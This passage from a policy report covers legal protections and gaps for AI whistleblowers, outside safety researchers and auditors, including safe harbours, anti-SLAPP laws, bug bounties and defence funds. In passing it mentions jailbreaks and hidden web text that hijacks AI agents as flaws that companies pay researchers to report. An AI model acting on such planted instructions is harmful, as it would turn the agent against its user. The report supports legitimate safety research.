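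| Employee who tells a regulator | Protected if the company broke the law; otherwise only for catastrophic risks and certain staff | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial | Protected if the company breached the AI Act | Protected if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Employee who tells an outside researcher | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected | Not protected |
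| Outside researcher with no contract | Anti-SLAPP law only | Anti-SLAPP law only | Anti-SLAPP rules in cross-border cases | No new protection |

Employees who report to a regulator have the best protection, but even that depends on what they report and who they are. Constantin reports that the House Democrats' letter to Altman also said two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would have protected a report about the poor monitoring if it broke OpenAI's published safety framework. If it broke no rule, the employees would have been protected only if they were among the covered staff and had good reason to expect a catastrophic incident. They could hardly have known in advance which of these grounds for protection a court would accept.

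An employee who talks to an outside researcher is in a much weaker position, because none of the American laws includes private safety researchers among the people who can receive a protected report. In the dispute over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, for example, having shared nothing confidential would mainly protect the three researchers from a claim for leaking secrets. A California employer could still dismiss them for talking to an outside researcher, because the law does not in itself forbid it.

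Excluding outside researchers is sensible in that a regulator has legal duties to protect trade secrets, whereas a private researcher might publish them or take a job with a competitor. But a regulator may not understand the warning. LawAI notes that the California authorities need more specialist expertise to assess these risks. An employee may also want to check a technical concern with an expert before making a formal accusation. Under the current lists, the employee has to go to an authority first or consult an outside expert without protection. A law could allow such consultation by naming a few outside bodies that accept a duty of secrecy.

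The outside researcher does not work for the company, so employment law offers no protection. If the company sues over the findings, a California researcher can file an anti-SLAPP motion, though the problems in federal court still apply. The motion would not help if the company closed the researcher's account. Protection against that would require a safe harbour or a different kind of law. The researcher could also send evidence of a misleading share filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards to outsiders as well as employees. A reward would help with legal bills, but it would probably arrive years later and would not stop a lawsuit.

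SB 53 does not protect auditors from retaliation, even when they assist a government investigation. The defence-bill amendment would extend protection to contractors, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the proposals cover only people a company pays. METR might therefore not be covered, because it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

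### Whether the laws change what companies do

A ban on retaliation helps only people who know about it and trust it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. It found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. SB 53 requires companies to post notices of employees' rights, which *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts among the law's strengths. But a notice may not reassure someone with millions of dollars in unsold shares. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity is retaliation, since the current proposals leave that question to the courts.

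They also recommend copying a financial rule that makes it illegal to impose a silencing agreement, even if the company never enforces it. Koch, who runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, is not neutral about stronger laws, but the proposal is a practical answer to the problem OpenAI's old exit terms created. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a record number of cases under the existing financial rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. That record doesn't clearly show that the rule works. It could mean that the commission was looking harder, or that companies were still writing illegal agreements more than a decade after the rule took effect.

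The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties. The economists did not find that employees exposed more frauds after a 2002 law gave them new protection. Their data ended two years later, so this shows at most that the law had no quick, large effect.

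It is even harder to tell whether anti-SLAPP laws reduce lawsuits, because a suit that a company decides not to file leaves no record. A rise in reported SLAPPs after a new law could mean only that more defendants had started using the term. A useful study would compare state and federal courts in Texas before and after the 2019 appeals ruling that the state's law does not apply in federal court. If the law deterred weak suits, more of them should have moved to federal court once claimants knew of the ruling. The EU directive requires member states to submit any figures they have on abusive cases each year, but the Commission's first report on the directive's effects is not due until May 2031.

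## Research permissions, defence funds and oversight bodies

Anti-SLAPP laws help researchers only once a company has sued them, and whistleblower laws rarely cover people who never worked for the company. A company can remove much of the risk itself by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish honest testing, though the value of that promise depends mostly on its exceptions.

### Two promises to researchers

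Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the testing as authorised under computer-access law, give up claims over bypassed technical protections, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

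Researchers need companies to promise both not to sue them and not to suspend their accounts. Midjourney could shut out the people testing its image generator without going to court, and a company that promised only to leave accounts open could still sue when researchers published their paper.

Researchers would qualify through their conduct and would not need a university post. They must test only the systems the rules cover, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Neither of the company's promises protects them from prosecution, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In some countries, for example, it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test.

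### What companies have agreed to

In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists found that few had kept the pledge, and noted that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

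Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but only if the research meets that standard "in our sole determination". Its bug bounty policy of May 2026, under which it pays people who report flaws, covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), harmful content and false answers. Researchers can report those to a separate email address. Someone who shows that Claude gives dangerous medical advice would therefore have trouble relying on Anthropic's promise.

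Anthropic also says in the policy that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but tells them to wait for its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for replying, so it could hold up a paper indefinitely. In Anthropic's favour, it generally presumes good faith if researchers follow the rules, and later changes to the policy do not affect flaws they have already disclosed.

OpenAI's extended safe harbour covered "academic model safety research" as of 2024, though its scope was somewhat unclear. In March 2026 the company began paying for reports of some safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI (2026) says it sometimes runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks, to which researchers can apply. The announcement describes rewards but does not mention legal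 protection, which may matter more to a researcher with an unwelcome finding.

Older technology companies have safe harbours written for conventional security work. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would cover testing for a bug that leaks customers' files but probably not for racial bias. Microsoft's safe harbour covers a bounty programme that pays $4,000 to $30,000 for qualifying reports on its Copilot assistant.

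The broadest wording comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, published in January 2026, covers research into any "unintended outcome" of an AI system. A company that adopts the statement exempts researchers from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report them. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. The statement doesn't expressly forbid account bans, though the exemption removes the usual reason for one.

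HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. The AI statement also covers only research reported to the company, so a researcher who publishes without telling it first may have no protection. A company cannot give permission on another's behalf. If an airline adopts the statement for a chatbot built on an outside developer's model, a tester who gets the chatbot to invent a refund policy is protected from action by the airline but not from action by the developer.

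### Who decides good faith

A company embarrassed by research is a poor judge of whether it was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say that companies should not have sole discretion over that decision, and that researchers should be able to justify their conduct in court. HackerOne tells companies and researchers to seek agreement and, if they can't agree, to look to accepted practice in the field. It also says a company should not withdraw protection afterwards. But it names no arbitrator, so a researcher might still need a lawyer if the dispute remains unresolved.

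Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that each institution receive its own API access and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. The paper acknowledges that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

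The main objection to safe harbours, that criminals could pose as researchers, is a weak argument against the legal promise. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon would break the conditions and lose the protection, and probably wasn't worried about a breach-of-contract suit anyway.

The objection is stronger against the technical promise. An account ban stops misuse immediately, whereas a later review of good faith may come after the model has given dangerous instructions. Approving researchers in advance makes sense for tests involving biological weapons. But it would spoil tests of whether the company notices abuse at all because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, such tests lose their value if the company gives the tester special treatment. For those tests, a fast, independent appeal after a ban would work better.

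Appeals would also help people whom automated systems ban by mistake. In autumn 2026 some users of OpenAI's coding tool lost their accounts after examining how their own devices worked, and an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental", according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*.

New laws could lead to more of these mistakes. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten such state bills contained a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI. A cautious developer might respond by blocking anything that resembles hacking.

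### Models from security and platform research

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. The policy also defines good-faith research in terms of security flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy may not cover a researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, although it closely fits one who breaks into the chatbot's database to prove that it is insecure and then reports the flaw.

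Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from US copyright law's ban on breaking technical locks, and an existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office rejected the request in 2024. It accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, including account bans, which a copyright exemption would not remove. That reasoning seems sound, and it suggests that most testers need a technical safe harbour, which protects them from account bans, more than a legal one, which protects them from lawsuits.

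The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get public data, such as posts and view counts, if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and are studying systemic risks in the EU. Only researchers who are affiliated with a research organisation and approved by a national regulator can get data that is not public.

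A company can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens trade secrets or security, but the company does not make the final decision. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. CCDH collected public posts in breach of X's terms, but a group doing the same kind of study in Europe might now be able to demand access to such posts.

This law is poorly suited to AI testing. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, so the feature is large enough to be designated. But most chatbot output appears in private conversations, and the right to request data does not allow researchers to try jailbreaks. The EU's AI Act is more useful for testing a model directly, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access for them. Those experts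 would not need the developer's invitation, but only the Commission can decide to send them.

### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

Auditors already have permission to test, but they may be sued or lose their next contract if their report is critical. Brundage and colleagues propose several changes, each addressing a different part of auditors' dependence on the companies they audit.

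One proposal is a legal safe harbour for auditors who follow established practice. Small audit organisations might avoid the most dangerous systems for fear that a company will sue if a critical report makes its share price fall, and a safe harbour would reduce that fear. The protection would be conditional, because injured people might have nobody to claim compensation from if the law shielded both the developer and an auditor who carelessly approved an unsafe model.

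Brundage and colleagues also suggest that developers publicly promise not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities. Such a promise could give an auditor grounds to object if the company cut off access during an assessment. It would do little for an auditor whose contract ended, unless the company also promised to explain why it was changing auditors or to hire them for several years at a time.

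The most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee AI auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards. It could inspect auditors' work, fine them and revoke their accreditation, which would discourage them from favouring clients. Several governments could appoint board members, making it harder for one government or the industry to capture the body.

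The American board also shows the limits of this idea, because the companies it covers still choose and pay their auditors. Supervision makes a dishonest report riskier but does not stop a client from replacing an honest auditor. The board also faces political opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the provision.

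Changing who pays auditors would probably do more for their independence than supervision alone. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least ten to stay within a 10% limit, and there are not that many leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, large customers or a fund controlled by a regulator pay instead, but they recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

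A shared fund need not be expensive. If developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid in 0.1%, the fund would have $100 million a year. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluators of AI models, had annual funding of £66 million. But a fund that let developers choose their own auditors would lack random assignment, an important part of the Gujarat pollution experiment.

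Research permissions, defence funds and oversight bodies are still mostly proposals. METR and other evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its voluntary standard requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. That gives auditors some bargaining power, but signing is voluntary and Meta declined.

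### Lawyers, money and a place to go

Even researchers with a good legal position need a lawyer to argue it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University take some researchers' cases without charge, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press helps journalists. All three choose their cases, so critics cannot count on their help.

| Organisation | Who can seek help | What it offers |
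|---|---|---|
| Security Research Legal Defense Fund | People facing legal trouble over good-faith security research | Money for lawyers |
| Climate Science Legal Defense Fund | Climate scientists | Free legal advice and help finding a lawyer |
| Reporters Shield | Member newsrooms and civil society groups that publish investigations | Legal defence in return for an annual fee |
| Whistleblower Aid | People who want to report wrongdoing lawfully | Lawyers and security advice |
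| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Current and former staff of AI companies | Anonymous questions to independent experts |
| Front Line Defenders | Human rights defenders at risk | Security grants of up to €7,500 |
| ProtectDefenders.eu | Human rights defenders at risk outside the EU | Emergency grants of up to €10,000 and help with temporary relocation |
| IIE Scholar Rescue Fund | Academics facing threats in their own countries | Up to $25,000 for a year at a host university |

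None of these is designed for outside researchers who test AI models. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund comes closest, but its focus on security could exclude someone who found a chatbot giving harmful advice. A legal fund for AI evaluators seems to exist only as an idea. The climate fund is a good precedent. It began in 2011 to help scientists fight demands for their emails, and it now also advises scientists before they get into legal trouble.

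Without a standing fund, critics rely on public appeals. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued the university and the three scientists behind the blog Data Colada for $25 million. The bloggers had reported signs of fabricated data in her papers, and she denied fabricating any. Supporters quickly raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence, and a judge dismissed the defamation claims the next year. But the three were well known among the people asked to donate, and a graduate student with an equally good case might raise very little.

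The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch runs, offers a service called Third Opinion for employees who want an expert opinion before they go to a regulator. It helps them phrase a question without including confidential information. This reduces the risk of breaching a contract, but American law still does not protect the conversation. Technology workers can also store their concerns in an encrypted "safe" run by Psst.org, whose lawyers look for others with similar information. Several workers are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one, but someone who knows of an urgent danger may not be able to wait for a match.

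Support for harassed researchers is mostly advice. The Researcher Support Consortium publishes guidance on steps universities can take before a campaign against one of their staff begins, such as deciding who will answer abusive messages. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also organises support among its members, but neither group can make a university defend a study in court.

Insurance could spread the cost of lawsuits, but critics are hard to insure. Policies for publishers often cover defamation, but insurers are reluctant to cover a dispute they already expect, as the Midas Project found after its subpoenas. If 200 small research groups each paid $1,500 a year into a mutual fund, its income of $300,000 would cover two legal cases at $150,000 each. If one company then took action against seven members at once, as OpenAI did with its subpoenas, the fund would need $1.05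 million at the same cost per case. It would need large reserves or a donor to cover bad years. Reporters Shield started with a pledge of up to $9 million from the US government's aid agency, which has since closed.

The emergency grants are meant for people in physical danger. A grant of €7,500 can pay for locks, cameras or a flight, and may save the life of someone opposing an illegal mine, but it would cover less than a month of a lawsuit that costs $150,000 a year. Most AI researchers in rich countries would be unlikely to qualify, and because they face a low risk of violence, the money is better spent on land defenders.

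### Protections and gaps

| Pressure | Protection that exists | What people have proposed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over a publication | Anti-SLAPP laws, free lawyers | A federal anti-SLAPP law in the US | Ten states have no law, and many federal courts do not apply state ones |
| Lawsuit over testing methods | Some company safe harbours | Safe harbours for all good-faith AI research | Jailbreaks and harmful answers are often excluded |
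| Non-party subpoena | Written objections, a request to a judge | An offer by the sender to pay legal fees | Small groups pay first and may never recover the cost |
| Official inquiry or visa ban | A court challenge | No specific proposal for researchers | The harm can come before any judge rules |
| Account ban | Company appeals, where offered | A technical safe harbour with independent review | Usually no right to get the account back |
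| Dismissal | Whistleblower laws | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Telling an outside researcher is rarely protected |
| Silencing clause | Limits on clauses that block reports to authorities | A wider ban on such clauses | Public criticism can still breach a contract |
| Loss of an auditor's access | Voluntary standards | An oversight body, central payment | The company can choose another auditor without giving a reason |
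| Surveillance | Laws on hacking, deception and personal data | Limits on sales of technology to hacking firms | A dossier from public sources is often legal and hard to detect |
| Smear or harassment | Defamation and stalking laws, support networks | Better preparation by employers | Anonymous attackers are hard to identify |
| Physical violence | Police, emergency grants, relocation | Stronger investigation of attacks | Help is scarce where police are absent or are the attackers |
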